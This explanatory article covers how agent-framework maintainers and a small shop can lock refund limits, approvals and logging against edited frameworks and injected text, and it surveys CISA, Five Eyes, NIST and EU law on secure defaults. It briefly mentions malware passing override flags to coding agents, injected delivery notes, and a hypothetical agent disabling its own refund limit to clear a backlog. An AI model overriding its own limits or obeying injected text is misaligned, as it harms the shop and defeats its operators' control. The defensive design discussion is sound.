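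That last response is a good model for the shop's framework. Until the framework has the policy, it can ignore every override and otherwise run normally. Customers can still look up orders and refunds still go through the default approval, so only people who rely on an override have to wait.

A small team can offer all this without running a policy server. The framework can read one file from a system folder that only an administrator can write to, and let that file tighten the developer's settings but never loosen them. If the file is missing, the framework has to run without a policy, or people without an administrator couldn't use it. A developer who can delete the file can therefore remove the lock, so the folder's permissions matter as much as the file's.

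### Enforcement outside the framework

A lock that has to survive an edited framework can sit in several places outside it, and each one costs something.

| Enforcer | What still holds after an edit | Lock-in | Privacy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent service | Limits on the tools that the service runs | High, because leaving means rebuilding the agent | The host handles conversations and tool results | Misses tools on the shop's own servers |
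| Network gateway | Limits on traffic that has no other way out | Low if it uses open standards | Its operator can read whatever it inspects | Misses anything that stays on the machine |
| Centrally managed Docker sandbox | File and network limits, if the agent can't run outside it | Moderate, because every machine needs Docker's software | Work can stay on the machine | Can't judge whether a permitted request is sensible |
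| Scoped credential | Limits on what the credential can do | Depends on what the payment company offers | Little changes, since the payment company already sees each refund | Covers one service |

**Hosted services** run the framework on the provider's systems, where developers cannot modify it. For instance, modifying a copy of Codex on a laptop has no effect on Codex cloud, which OpenAI runs.

An organisation's own policy may not apply when its work runs on a host's servers. Anthropic explains that sessions on its servers don't read the policy on a developer's machine. Remote sessions of Cowork also don't fetch the Claude Code policy from the web console, although limits on where users may get plugins still apply. A company that moves work to a host therefore relies mostly on the host's locks instead of its own, and should check what the host enforces before moving.

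A gateway is a server that inspects requests on their way to another service. For example, it might block any refund above $50. An edited framework can bypass the gateway and contact the payment company directly, unless a firewall blocks that route or the agent lacks the payment key. In Docker's sandboxes, for example, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to each outgoing request, and Docker says the agent can't read it. An organisation can also set network rules that override those on each machine.

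Hiding the key prevents theft but does not prevent misuse. The proxy would add the key to both fraudulent and honest refund requests, so something still has to check the amount. A gateway can do that only if it decrypts the request, which also lets its operator read customers' details. Anthropic treats such access as sensitive. In an interactive session, the user has to approve a policy from the server before Claude Code's sandbox proxy may decrypt traffic.

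**A scoped credential** puts the limit in the service that pays. Not every payment company will offer the limits the shop wants, but the shop can put a small refund service of its own in front of the payment company. The refund service holds the payment key and runs on a separate server. The agent gets a credential that can only request refunds, and each request goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends an order number and an amount.
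2. The refund service looks up the price and the original card itself, so the agent can't choose where the money goes.
3. It refuses any refund above $50, above the order's remaining value, or above a total of $500 for the day.
4. For a refund over a limit, it waits for an employee to approve the exact amount with a separate login that the agent never sees.
5. It pays the refund and returns the result.

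The daily limit on total refunds matters because a limit on single refunds is easy to avoid. An attacker with enough orders to exploit could take $5,000 as 100 refunds of $50. With the daily limit, the refund service stops after ten. The service has to add each refund to the total before paying it, or 100 requests that arrive at the same moment could all pass.

Even if the framework had no checks, the agent could still move at most $500 a day with its credential. But the limit also applies on the night of the kettle recall, when the shop needs to issue 120 refunds of $30 each. The refund service would stop after 16 of them, at $480, whatever override the developer had written. To issue them all, someone would have to raise the limit beforehand.

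If the developer controls the refund service's settings and the payment key, the refund limit protects the shop from the model and from a compromised agent, but not from the developer. To protect against all three, the shop's owner or accountant has to control the settings and the key instead.

### Developers who have no administrator

Many people who install an agent framework work alone, with nobody else to write a policy for them, so the closest they can get is to act as their own administrator. Anthropic points out that users can put the lock on bypass mode in their own settings but can remove it just as easily. A managed settings file in the system folder is harder to change because editing it usually requires an administrator's password. That requirement gives the developer a moment to reconsider and stops an agent running under an ordinary account from editing the file, unless that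 account can run administrator commands without a password.

A managed settings file also protects deny rules from mods, which are extensions that can approve tool calls. By default, a mod can't override a deny rule if the machine has managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login. Without either, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, so a solo developer's deny rules are weaker than a company's until the developer writes a managed policy.

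When a freelancer builds an agent for a shop, the client is a better candidate to hold the lock, because the money belongs to the client. The client can keep the payment account and give the freelancer a limited credential. A developer who owns the shop could ask the payment company for a limit that takes 24 hours to raise, and for an email whenever somebody tries to raise it. Even without a second person, an attacker who took over the server at night would have to wait, and the owner would probably have read the email by then.

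Some developers will have none of these options and will have only the framework's own locks and defaults. Maintainers who add an administrator's policy file should therefore not loosen the defaults, assuming that an administrator will tighten them.

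## What secure-by-default standards ask for

A developer with no administrator depends on the defaults that a framework's maintainers chose. Government agencies and security groups publish standards for these choices, but unlike the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the standards are voluntary. A standard can recommend a safe default, a safe default that people may change once they know the risk, or a protection that nobody can switch off. The standards most relevant to agent frameworks mainly recommend the first two. Where they recommend a protection that can't be switched off, the restriction usually applies to the agent, not the developer.

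### CISA's Secure by Design guidance

*Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* is the most general of these standards. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with 17 partner organisations and updated it in October 2023. It also applies to makers of AI software, although CISA concedes that smaller makers may struggle with many of its suggestions.

CISA's central demand is that "a secure configuration should be the default baseline." Customers can still change the configuration, but the product should make them acutely aware that doing so raises their risk. CISA compares this to seat belts. Every new car has them and chimes if the driver doesn't buckle up, but it still drives.

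CISA often allows exceptions even where its wording sounds absolute. In one heading, it tells makers to "mandate" that administrators use multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. In the text below, it asks only that makers make this "opt-out rather than opt-in" and keep prompting administrators who have not turned it on.

CISA is stricter about passwords that every copy of a product shares. A product should either make the administrator set a strong password during installation or come with a unique one. OpenClaw's gateway similarly generates a token for a user who has not chosen an authentication mode.

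CISA comes closest to asking for hard requirements in its general advice on settings. It says each new setting gives users more to think about, so "ideally, a setting should not exist" and the product should behave in the most secure way. But it accepts that some configuration is necessary, and asks that the default be safe against common threats.

Customers should also get high-quality audit logs "at no extra charge or additional configuration." For a free package, it is mainly the configuration requirement that matters. Microsoft's Agent Framework and LangChain don't meet this requirement, because neither keeps a trace until someone sets up a destination.

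CISA also wants software makers to remove insecure features even if this breaks customers' programs. AutoGen accepted such breakage when it began running model-written code in a container by default. Google avoided it by leaving Android's older certificate interfaces in place.

### Loosening guides and repeated warnings

Many makers ship products with weak settings and a hardening guide, which tells customers how to secure them. CISA objects that many organisations never learn the guide exists, and that attackers can use it to find insecure features. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so Anthropic's instructions for turning it on are a hardening guide in this sense.

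CISA wants makers to publish a loosening guide instead. The product starts out secure, and the guide explains which protections a customer may need to relax and what each change risks. For the shop's framework, the entry on the refund override might read:

> `pay_refunds_without_approval` lets the agent pay refunds that no employee has seen. If an attacker misleads the agent while the override is on, you can lose up to the total you set. The override is meant for a known batch of refunds and should end when you expect the batch to finish. If you pay small refunds every night, a permanent rule is a better choice.

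The entry gives the risk as an amount of money because CISA thinks customers' senior executives should make these decisions. At the shop, that person is the owner, who may never have opened agent.toml.

Attackers can also read a loosening guide, but it normally helps them only against customers who have loosened something, whereas a hardening guide helps them against everyone who has not followed it. The exception is an override that attackers can set themselves, such as the flags that the Nx malware passed to coding agents.

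For customers who stay in "truly unsafe states", CISA asks for "timely and repeated alerts". It suggests that a product could make an administrator acknowledge the missing protection at every login, or disable some features until the protection is turned on. Claude Code's warning about bypass mode falls short because it never reappears once the user has accepted it. OpenClaw does better by logging a warning every time its gateway starts without authentication.

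Neither kind of warning suits the shop well, because its agent may run on a server for weeks between restarts. The framework could send the owner a daily message with the number and total value of refunds paid, for as long as they go out without approval. It should save such messages for the most dangerous overrides, since CISA warns about alert fatigue.

### The guidance after its leaders left CISA

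CISA also asked companies to pledge to build safer products. About 300 had signed by April 2025, when Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two officials who helped lead the initiative, resigned, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Acting director Bridget Bean said in a statement that the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

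CISA has since had less capacity for such work. In *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, Geller (2026) reported that the agency was still recovering from major workforce cuts when it released a four-year strategy in October 2026. Two weeks later, the initiative's former leaders started a nonprofit to continue the effort from outside the agency. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) say they will measure the state of software security and try to change the incentives that reward speed over safety.

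The 2023 text is still useful, and the 2026 guidance on agents that CISA co-wrote refers readers to Secure by Design. But a maintainer who follows it should not expect CISA to check the result.

### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) deals with agents directly. Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026) on 1 May.

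The agencies make more than 100 recommendations without ranking them. Their advice on designing agents is mainly for developers, advice on developing them is for developers and vendors, and advice on deploying and operating them is for vendors and operators. Vendors therefore appear on both sides of the table below. The table's first subject is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

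| Subject | Asked of developers and vendors | Asked of vendors and operators |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give each agent its own identity and the minimum permissions. Restrict it to approved tools and versions. Stop it from changing its own privileges | Keep privileges as narrow as the task allows. Issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. Check authority at every request |
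| Human approval | Build in points where people can watch, interrupt, approve and reverse what the agent does. For high stakes, require a person's approval as well as agreement among several agents | Allow no high-impact action without prior approval. Do not let the agent decide which actions need it. Hold requests to delete logs until a person has approved them |
| Logging | Log by default. Record tool use and its results in a form that people can read | Monitor internal steps as well as inputs and outputs. Record changes of identity and privilege. Keep agents from writing to the logs |
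| Failing safely | Build in fail-safe defaults, limits on the damage and a way back to an earlier version | Make agents stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. Keep part of the system working when another part fails |

The agencies have no separate label for framework maintainers, who do much of what the agencies call design and development. To the shop, though, the framework is a third-party component, which the agencies say to obtain from a trusted source and keep up to date.

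The right-hand column still concerns maintainers, because the agencies suggest that developers read it to make sure operators can follow the guidance in it. For example, operators should have a central service check the agent's authority at every request. The shop can do this only if the framework lets it connect such a service and waits for its answer.

One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles the shop. A company's agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and gives it broad access at startup. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions it stored earlier, so the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check. Because the agent is poorly isolated from other agents, the attacker then reaches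 the ones that handle billing and refunds.

Saltzer and Schroeder's suspicion of stored decisions applies to this scenario. If a framework ties each approval to one amount and one account, the attacker has no reusable "allow" to exploit. The scenario is also a reason to use a separate credential for refunds, so that an attacker who takes over order lookups cannot issue refunds.

### What the agent must not override

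ASD's ACSC and its partners are firmest about restricting the agent itself. They ask for "constraints and guardrails that agents cannot override" and say agents must not be able to change their own privileges. An agent approved for low-risk tasks must also be unable to move on to riskier ones by itself. They do not recommend that maintainers stop developers from removing a safety layer.

This supports a lock that restricts only the model, like the one that keeps OpenClaw's agent from changing most of its settings through the settings tool. A framework can also fix the list of tools when a run starts. Then, if the shop's developer registered only the order lookup, a connected MCP server could not add a refund tool halfway through a conversation.

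Some of the agencies' advice is hard to reconcile. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that rules out the shop's agent, which sees customers' addresses and pays out money. Yet they also describe in detail how to approve high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. Maintainers can't decide for every shop whether an agent should issue refunds, but they can keep refund tools out of the beginner's tutorial, since developers copy it.

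The agencies also give no measurements of how well their practices work, and they acknowledge that methods for evaluating agent security are still immature. Such measurements matter most for human approval, which protects less as reviewers tire of approving requests, but the recommendations don't mention how many requests one reviewer can handle.

In July, ASD (2026) referred organisations back to the guidance and said that oversight may include logging and a way to halt an agent. A framework can supply both. A halt command should work without the model's cooperation, for instance by having the permission check refuse every further call.

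### NIST's work, and other standards

CISA recommends that software makers document how they follow the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from NIST, the US standards institute. The SSDF is a set of high-level practices for each stage of writing software. CISA links it to code review, security testing and a way for researchers to report vulnerabilities. The maintainers of an agent framework need all three for the function that checks tool calls, since a mistake there affects every agent built on the framework.

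NIST did several pieces of work specific to agents in 2026. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative set March and April deadlines for commenting or joining listening sessions, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and prove what they may do. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. NIST intends the taxonomy to provide common terms for later standards and practice guides, so maintainers can use it to describe threats but probably won't find a list of settings in it.

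The most practical of these documents is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies use "super intelligence" to mean what most people call AI. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to those that deploy such agents. They include securing the monitors and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work.

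The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. An agent that disabled its own refund limit to get through a backlog would meet this definition. A refund caused by an attacker's delivery note would not, because the attacker gave the instruction. The shop should prepare for both cases, and the same locked settings file helps with each.

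The next table leaves out the SSDF, the UK's Software Security Code of Practice, the OpenSSF baseline for open-source projects and the OWASP list of risks for agentic applications. A maintainer should check each one before claiming to follow it.

| Source | Subject | Operative words | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Configuration | "A secure configuration should be the default baseline" | A safe default with an informed way out |
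| CISA | Multifactor authentication for administrators | "opt-out rather than opt-in" | A safe default with an informed way out |
| CISA | Audit logs | "at no extra charge or additional configuration" | A safe default |
| CISA | Shared default passwords | "Products should not come with default passwords that are universally shared" | No way out |
| CISA | Settings in general | "Ideally, a setting should not exist" | No way out, as an ideal |
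| ASD’s ACSC | Logging | "by default" | A safe default |
| ASD’s ACSC | Uncertain situations | "fail-safe by default" | A safe default |
| ASD’s ACSC | High-impact actions | "without prior human approval" | No way out for the agent, while designers or operators decide which actions need approval |
| ASD’s ACSC | Guardrails | "that agents cannot override" | No way out for the agent |

### The standards applied to the shop

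Much of the shop framework's design already fits these standards. It requires approval for payments by default and logs every tool call to a local file without configuration. If the permission check breaks, refunds wait while order lookups continue, which meets both of the Five Eyes requests about failing safely. The refund limit is in a file that the agent can read but not change.

ASD's ACSC and its partners want the results of tool calls logged in human-readable form, but the framework's minimal log event contains only a hash of the arguments. The maintainers can add the outcome in plain words, such as "refund paid" or "refused, over limit", without recording anything about the customer. A shop that also wants to record amounts and messages can turn on the separate content store. The default log would still be less comprehensive than the agencies recommend, but it would protect customers'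 privacy. The agencies also want the agent kept from writing to the log, and for that the shop needs the sandbox around the agent's shell commands.

For the kettle recall, the owner can approve the whole batch of refunds beforehand, including the limit on each refund, the total and the end time. Although the agent then pays 120 refunds overnight without asking anyone, this arguably satisfies the advice on prior human approval better than 120 separate prompts would, because the owner considers the whole $3,600 once, during the day.

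### Where the two sets of guidance pull apart

Under CISA's ideal, the maintainers would require approval for every refund, even everyday ones, and offer no setting to change that. ASD's ACSC and its Five Eyes partners want actions classified by their likely impact and how easily they can be reversed, with designers or operators deciding which ones need approval. The maintainers can't make that judgement for both a jeweller and a kettle shop, so the operator needs a setting for which refunds require approval.

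Requiring an employee to approve every refund may stop less fraud than requiring approval only above a threshold, because an employee who has to approve every small refund will probably be less alert when a large fraudulent one appears. The threshold still has to be combined with a daily limit on total refunds.

CISA allows necessary configuration, so the maintainers can follow both. They can leave out any setting that would remove the check on every refund, but let the operator set the amount above which a person must approve. That amount starts at zero, so every refund needs approval until the operator raises it, and the loosening guide explains how much an attacker could take through refunds below the new limit.

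## What the law requires of framework developers

A maintainer can't be fined for ignoring CISA's advice, but breaking a law can be expensive. As of early December 2026, none of the laws described below expressly requires an open-source agent framework to include a layer that developers can't remove. The laws that can apply to a framework mostly regulate its defaults. People who sell software or build high-risk AI systems have heavier duties, and they need a framework that lets them meet those duties.

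### Security requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU. Manufacturers must assess their product's risks and then meet every applicable requirement in the Act's first annex. The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Six of the requirements concern the safety layers of an agent framework.

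| Point | What the product must do | Does the Act mention a way out? | Example in an agent framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | Arrive with a secure default configuration, and let users reset it | It regulates only the default | Payments need approval after a fresh installation |
| 2(d) | Prevent unauthorised access, for instance through authentication | No | Remote connections need a token |
| 2(f) | Protect commands, programs and configuration from changes the user has not authorised | Only the user's authorisation | The agent can't edit its own refund limit |
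| 2(g) | Process only the data it needs | No | The log contains a hash instead of the customer's message |
| 2(j) | Limit the routes open to an attacker | No | The framework has no older function that runs tools unchecked |
| 2(l) | Record and monitor relevant internal activity | Yes, the user must be able to opt out | The framework logs every tool call by default |

Point 2(b) covers only the settings a product ships with, so it would not stop the shop's developer from turning on pay_refunds_without_approval. A framework could meet the reset requirement with one command that removes every override, which would help a developer who inherits someone else's installation. A manufacturer and a business customer may agree on a different default only for a tailor-made product, so this exception does not cover a package that anyone can download.

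A manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover overrides even if they are off by default, because it must cover reasonably foreseeable use, including unintended but likely uses. Bypass mode is so common in Claude Code that the maker of a coding agent could hardly call its use unforeseeable. The manufacturer also has to tell users how changes to the product can affect the security of their data, and which foreseeable misuses may create significant risks. This effectively requires manufacturers to provide something close to CISA's loosening guide.

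Points 2(d) and 2(f) come closest to requiring safety layers that developers cannot remove. A framework that lets the model edit its safety settings would have trouble meeting point 2(f), because injected text could lead an agent to raise its own refund limit without the user's authorisation. A gateway that accepts remote connections without authentication would have similar trouble with point 2(d). Both requirements apply only where the risk assessment makes them relevant, so a manufacturer could probably still justify an unauthenticated mode for tests on one machine.

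It is too early to know how strictly authorities will read these points. Manufacturers may presume they comply if they follow a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard the EU has officially cited for this purpose. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU had cited no such standard for this Act by that date. The Commission's guidance is not binding.

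### Mandatory logging and the right to opt out

Point 2(l) requires manufacturers to provide recording "with an opt-out mechanism for the user". A manufacturer whose framework logs every tool call and offers no way to turn logging off would meet the recording requirement but violate the opt-out requirement.

The minimal event designed for the shop's framework nearly avoids the conflict, because a developer can have it discarded. It is debatable whether that counts as opting out of recording, since the framework still records the event briefly. Maintainers who count as manufacturers would be safer with a documented setting that stops the log. The last event logged can include the account that changed the setting, so an auditor can tell a deliberate choice from a fault.

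Point 2(l) doesn't require the logging opt-out to be "clear and easy-to-use", as point 2(c) does for the opt-out from automatic security updates. A manufacturer could therefore accept the logging opt-out only from agent.toml, which the agent can't change, and refuse it from an environment variable.

The Act also doesn't define "user". When a shop installs a framework, the natural reading is that the user is the shop, not each employee and certainly not the model. On that reading, the owner could use an administrator lock to keep logging enabled for every developer, because the owner would be declining the opt-out on the shop's behalf. Maintainers who are not manufacturers don't have to offer an opt-out.

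### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under the Act, a manufacturer is a person or organisation that develops a product, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. This includes free products supplied as part of a commercial activity. For open-source software, the test is whether its publisher makes money from it. The Commission's *CRA draft guidance* (March 2026) gives many examples. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, describes the same main rules.

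| What the publisher does | Does the Act treat the software as on the market? |
|---|---|
| Charges for the software or some of its features | Yes |
| Sells one edition and gives away a nearly identical one | The paid edition only |
| Gives the software away and sells separate training or consultancy | No |
| Accepts voluntary donations | Normally not |
| Gives security updates only to donors | Yes |
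| Gives away an application through which users buy other services | Yes |
| Is a non-profit that spends all its surplus on its non-profit aims | No |

Whoever publishes the framework and controls its releases is responsible for it. The shop's developer does not become responsible for the framework by contributing a bug fix, even with permission to change the code directly.

Under one of the commercial tests, software counts as commercial if people can use it only by letting the publisher process personal data for reasons other than security, compatibility or interoperability. Suppose a free framework sends its maintainers full traces, including customers' messages, which they use to plan new features. If developers can't remove this tracing, the exempt project could become a regulated product. A local log that never reaches the maintainers doesn't raise this problem.

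The Act also gives a manufacturer's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially, at least for the part they changed. A consultancy that patched out the payment check and sold the result to shops would probably have these duties, but a shop that removed the check from its own copy would not, because it doesn't supply that copy to anyone.

Running a website doesn't make the shop a manufacturer, since the Act generally leaves out software that customers only reach remotely. Offering an app could make it one. A free app for buying the shop's goods is commercial, and the Act also covers remote processing that the app needs for one of its functions, which would seem to include a support chat that runs on the shop's agent. The shop would then have to exercise due diligence over the framework, report any vulnerability it found to the maintainers, and share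 any fix it wrote.

### Stewards and reporting deadlines

Some organisations support open-source software over the long term without selling it. The Act calls them stewards if they play a main role in keeping the software viable and intend it for commercial use, for example as a component in other companies' products. Only a legal person, such as a company or foundation, can be a steward. An individual who publishes free software and makes no money from it has no duties under the Act.

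Stewards must write a security policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. They must cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop. The annex's requirements for products don't apply to them, so a steward has no legal duty to choose a secure default or offer an opt-out from logging. The European Union also exempts stewards from administrative fines. A manufacturer that fails to meet the annex risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

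Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must report severe security incidents on a similar timetable. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) explains that stewards' duties start only in December 2027. Before then, a manufacturer that traces an attack to an open-source component may still ask the project's maintainers for help.

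A flaw that let injected text skip the approval check would clearly be a vulnerability. An attack through a documented override is harder to classify because the maintainers may consider the override a feature. But the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and malware that passes the override flag to an agent arguably exploits such a weakness.

The reporting duty covers products already on sale. The other duties don't apply to products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. Frameworks change often, so they may not keep this exemption for long. For example, a 2028 release that adds a shell tool could change the product's risks enough to count as a substantial modification.

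### Logging and oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) places its main duties on systems it classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, education or credit decisions. A general agent framework has no such purpose. The shop's support agent isn't high-risk either, although the shop must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system.

If a developer uses the framework to build an agent that ranks job applicants, the Act treats the developer's company as the provider of a high-risk system. The organisation that uses the agent is its deployer, and a company that builds one for itself is both.

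Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. Because Article 12 requires only the ability to log, a provider can include an off switch and also comply with the Cyber Resilience Act's opt-out. But a deployer that turned logging off would breach its own duty to keep logs. Providers should therefore turn logging on by default and warn deployers to leave it on.

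Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

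None of this requires a person to approve every tool call, which would risk approval fatigue. A framework helps the provider more by offering a reliable halt command, human approval for chosen actions, and a way to lock both in place on the deployer's machines.

Article 25(4) requires a business that supplies tools or components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. The article exempts people who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free and open-source licence. According to the Act's recitals, the open-source exemptions should not cover monetised components, such as those offered with paid support or through a software platform, so publishing code does not guarantee the exemption.

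Nobody has to comply with Articles 12 and 14 yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, from 2 December 2026 the amendment also bans using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

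### Liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless, and it now expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law.

The directive gives manufacturers a financial reason to choose safe settings, though it doesn't prescribe any. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it has to consider the product's foreseeable use and the safety rules that apply to it, including security rules. If a manufacturer's default broke the Cyber Resilience Act and someone was hurt as a result, the breach would help the injured person's case.

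Fraudulent refunds mostly fall outside the directive. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and the loss of data they don't use professionally, so the shop couldn't use it to recover $5,000 from the framework's maintainers. If an agent deleted someone's family photos, that person might have a claim.

Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds such software into a product may be liable for a defect in the software, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. The Commission's *CRA draft guidance* adds that mere source code isn't a product under the directive, though national law may still make its maker liable. Python frameworks reach developers largely as source code, but they run as soon as someone installs them, so a company that supplies one commercially shouldn't rely on the source-code exception until a court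 has considered it.

### The UK's ban on shared default passwords

The UK has outlawed one insecure default. Since 29 April 2024, regulations under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 have required passwords on consumer devices that connect to a network, such as cameras and smart speakers, to be unique to each device or chosen by the user. A manufacturer that supplies a unique password can't base it on a simple counter or other easily guessed pattern. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

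The law covers physical products, so it doesn't apply to a downloaded agent framework. It is still a useful precedent because it is narrow. An inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords, whereas checking that a product is "secure by default" takes a risk assessment and expert judgement. The regulations also ban bad default passwords set by manufacturers but leave users free to choose a weak password of their own.

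An equally narrow rule for agent frameworks might ban defaults that allow remote control without authentication. OpenClaw's gateway already meets that standard. A rule requiring every sandbox to be on would be much harder to write, because operating systems differ in what they can enforce.

### Proposals and rules outside Europe

Three bills in the US Congress, none of them law, would regulate the most capable AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

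The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing agents because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. As described, if OpenAI's model made an unintended payment through the shop's framework, the claim would be against OpenAI, not the small team that wrote the loop. A company that publishes both a model and a framework would therefore have a strong reason to care about the framework's defaults.

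California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't require anyone to include a safety layer, and the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, so they don't affect a framework that doesn't include such a model.

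Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents, and advises them to limit what an agent can access and to choose which points require a person's approval. Maintainers of agent frameworks can make those choices easy to implement, but the document doesn't require them to set any particular default.

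China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a maintainer who only publishes code, but they may cover a company that runs a public agent. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on technologies including some for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. It governs who may send technology abroad and does not affect which safety settings a developer can change.

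### The debate over duties for maintainers

EU lawmakers justify the steward regime by the importance of open-source software that nobody sells. A flaw in a free component can reach every product that contains it, and the people who control its releases can fix it once for everyone. The same reasoning applies to defaults. If 10,000 shops install a framework, its maintainers can turn on payment approval in one release. Otherwise, 10,000 developers would each have to notice that it was missing.

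Open-source organisations objected strongly to early drafts of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Python Software Foundation argued in 2023 that it could become financially liable for any product that contained Python, even though it earned nothing from them. In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of the same year, the US government also argued that responsibility should fall on the companies most able to prevent harm rather than on the open-source developer of a component in a commercial product.

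The final Act addressed much of this objection. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* quotes Mike Milinkovich, who directs the Eclipse Foundation, as saying "in general, we are pleased with the outcome". In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the July guidance, partly because it reduced the risk that routine security fixes would bring disproportionate paperwork.

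Even light duties only work if people know about them. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reported OpenSSF's warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the compliance deadline and unready for it. Many of them may have no duties, but a volunteer who can't tell whether a donation button creates a legal risk may stop publishing, leaving the project with no maintainer to fix security flaws.

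The exemption for volunteers leaves a gap. The Act relies on manufacturers to check the free components they use, but a shop that runs an agent only on its website is usually not a manufacturer. If a hobbyist's popular framework lets agents pay refunds without approval by default, the Act may not require the hobbyist or the shop to correct this. Data protection law covers the customers' addresses, and the shop bears the financial loss, but neither changes the default for other shops.

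A legal duty on every maintainer would be a poor way to close this gap, because volunteers could avoid it by withdrawing their code. It would be more reasonable to extend the secure-default duty to companies that act as stewards, since they already pay staff to control releases. Lawmakers should be more cautious about requiring locks, because they know even less than maintainers about where a framework will run and can't add exemptions as quickly.

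### Duties in three cases

Suppose one person publishes a free agent framework as a hobby and accepts donations that come with no special access. She isn't a manufacturer, and as an individual she can't be a steward. The AI Act exempts her from signing agreements with providers of high-risk systems, and the Product Liability Directive exempts software she supplies outside a commercial activity. She may lock her log without offering an opt-out, or ship no log.

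If the developer of a free framework starts to sell an edition with an approval dashboard, she becomes the manufacturer of that edition under the Cyber Resilience Act. The paid edition will need secure defaults and a way to opt out of logging, while the free edition stays outside the Act. If she forms a company that publishes both, the company will probably be the steward of the free one. Including the opt-out in both editions from the start would be simplest, because she would then have only one logging system to maintain.

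The Commission's *CRA draft guidance* has examples that support different answers on whether a free framework is on the market when its publisher sells access to a model that goes with it. A free VPN app through which users can pay for extra servers is on the market. Free libraries that the maker of an operating system publishes for that system's users are not on the market if the company doesn't monetise them, and the company is their steward. A framework that works only with the company's paid model looks more like the VPN app, while one that works equally well with rival models looks more like the libraries.

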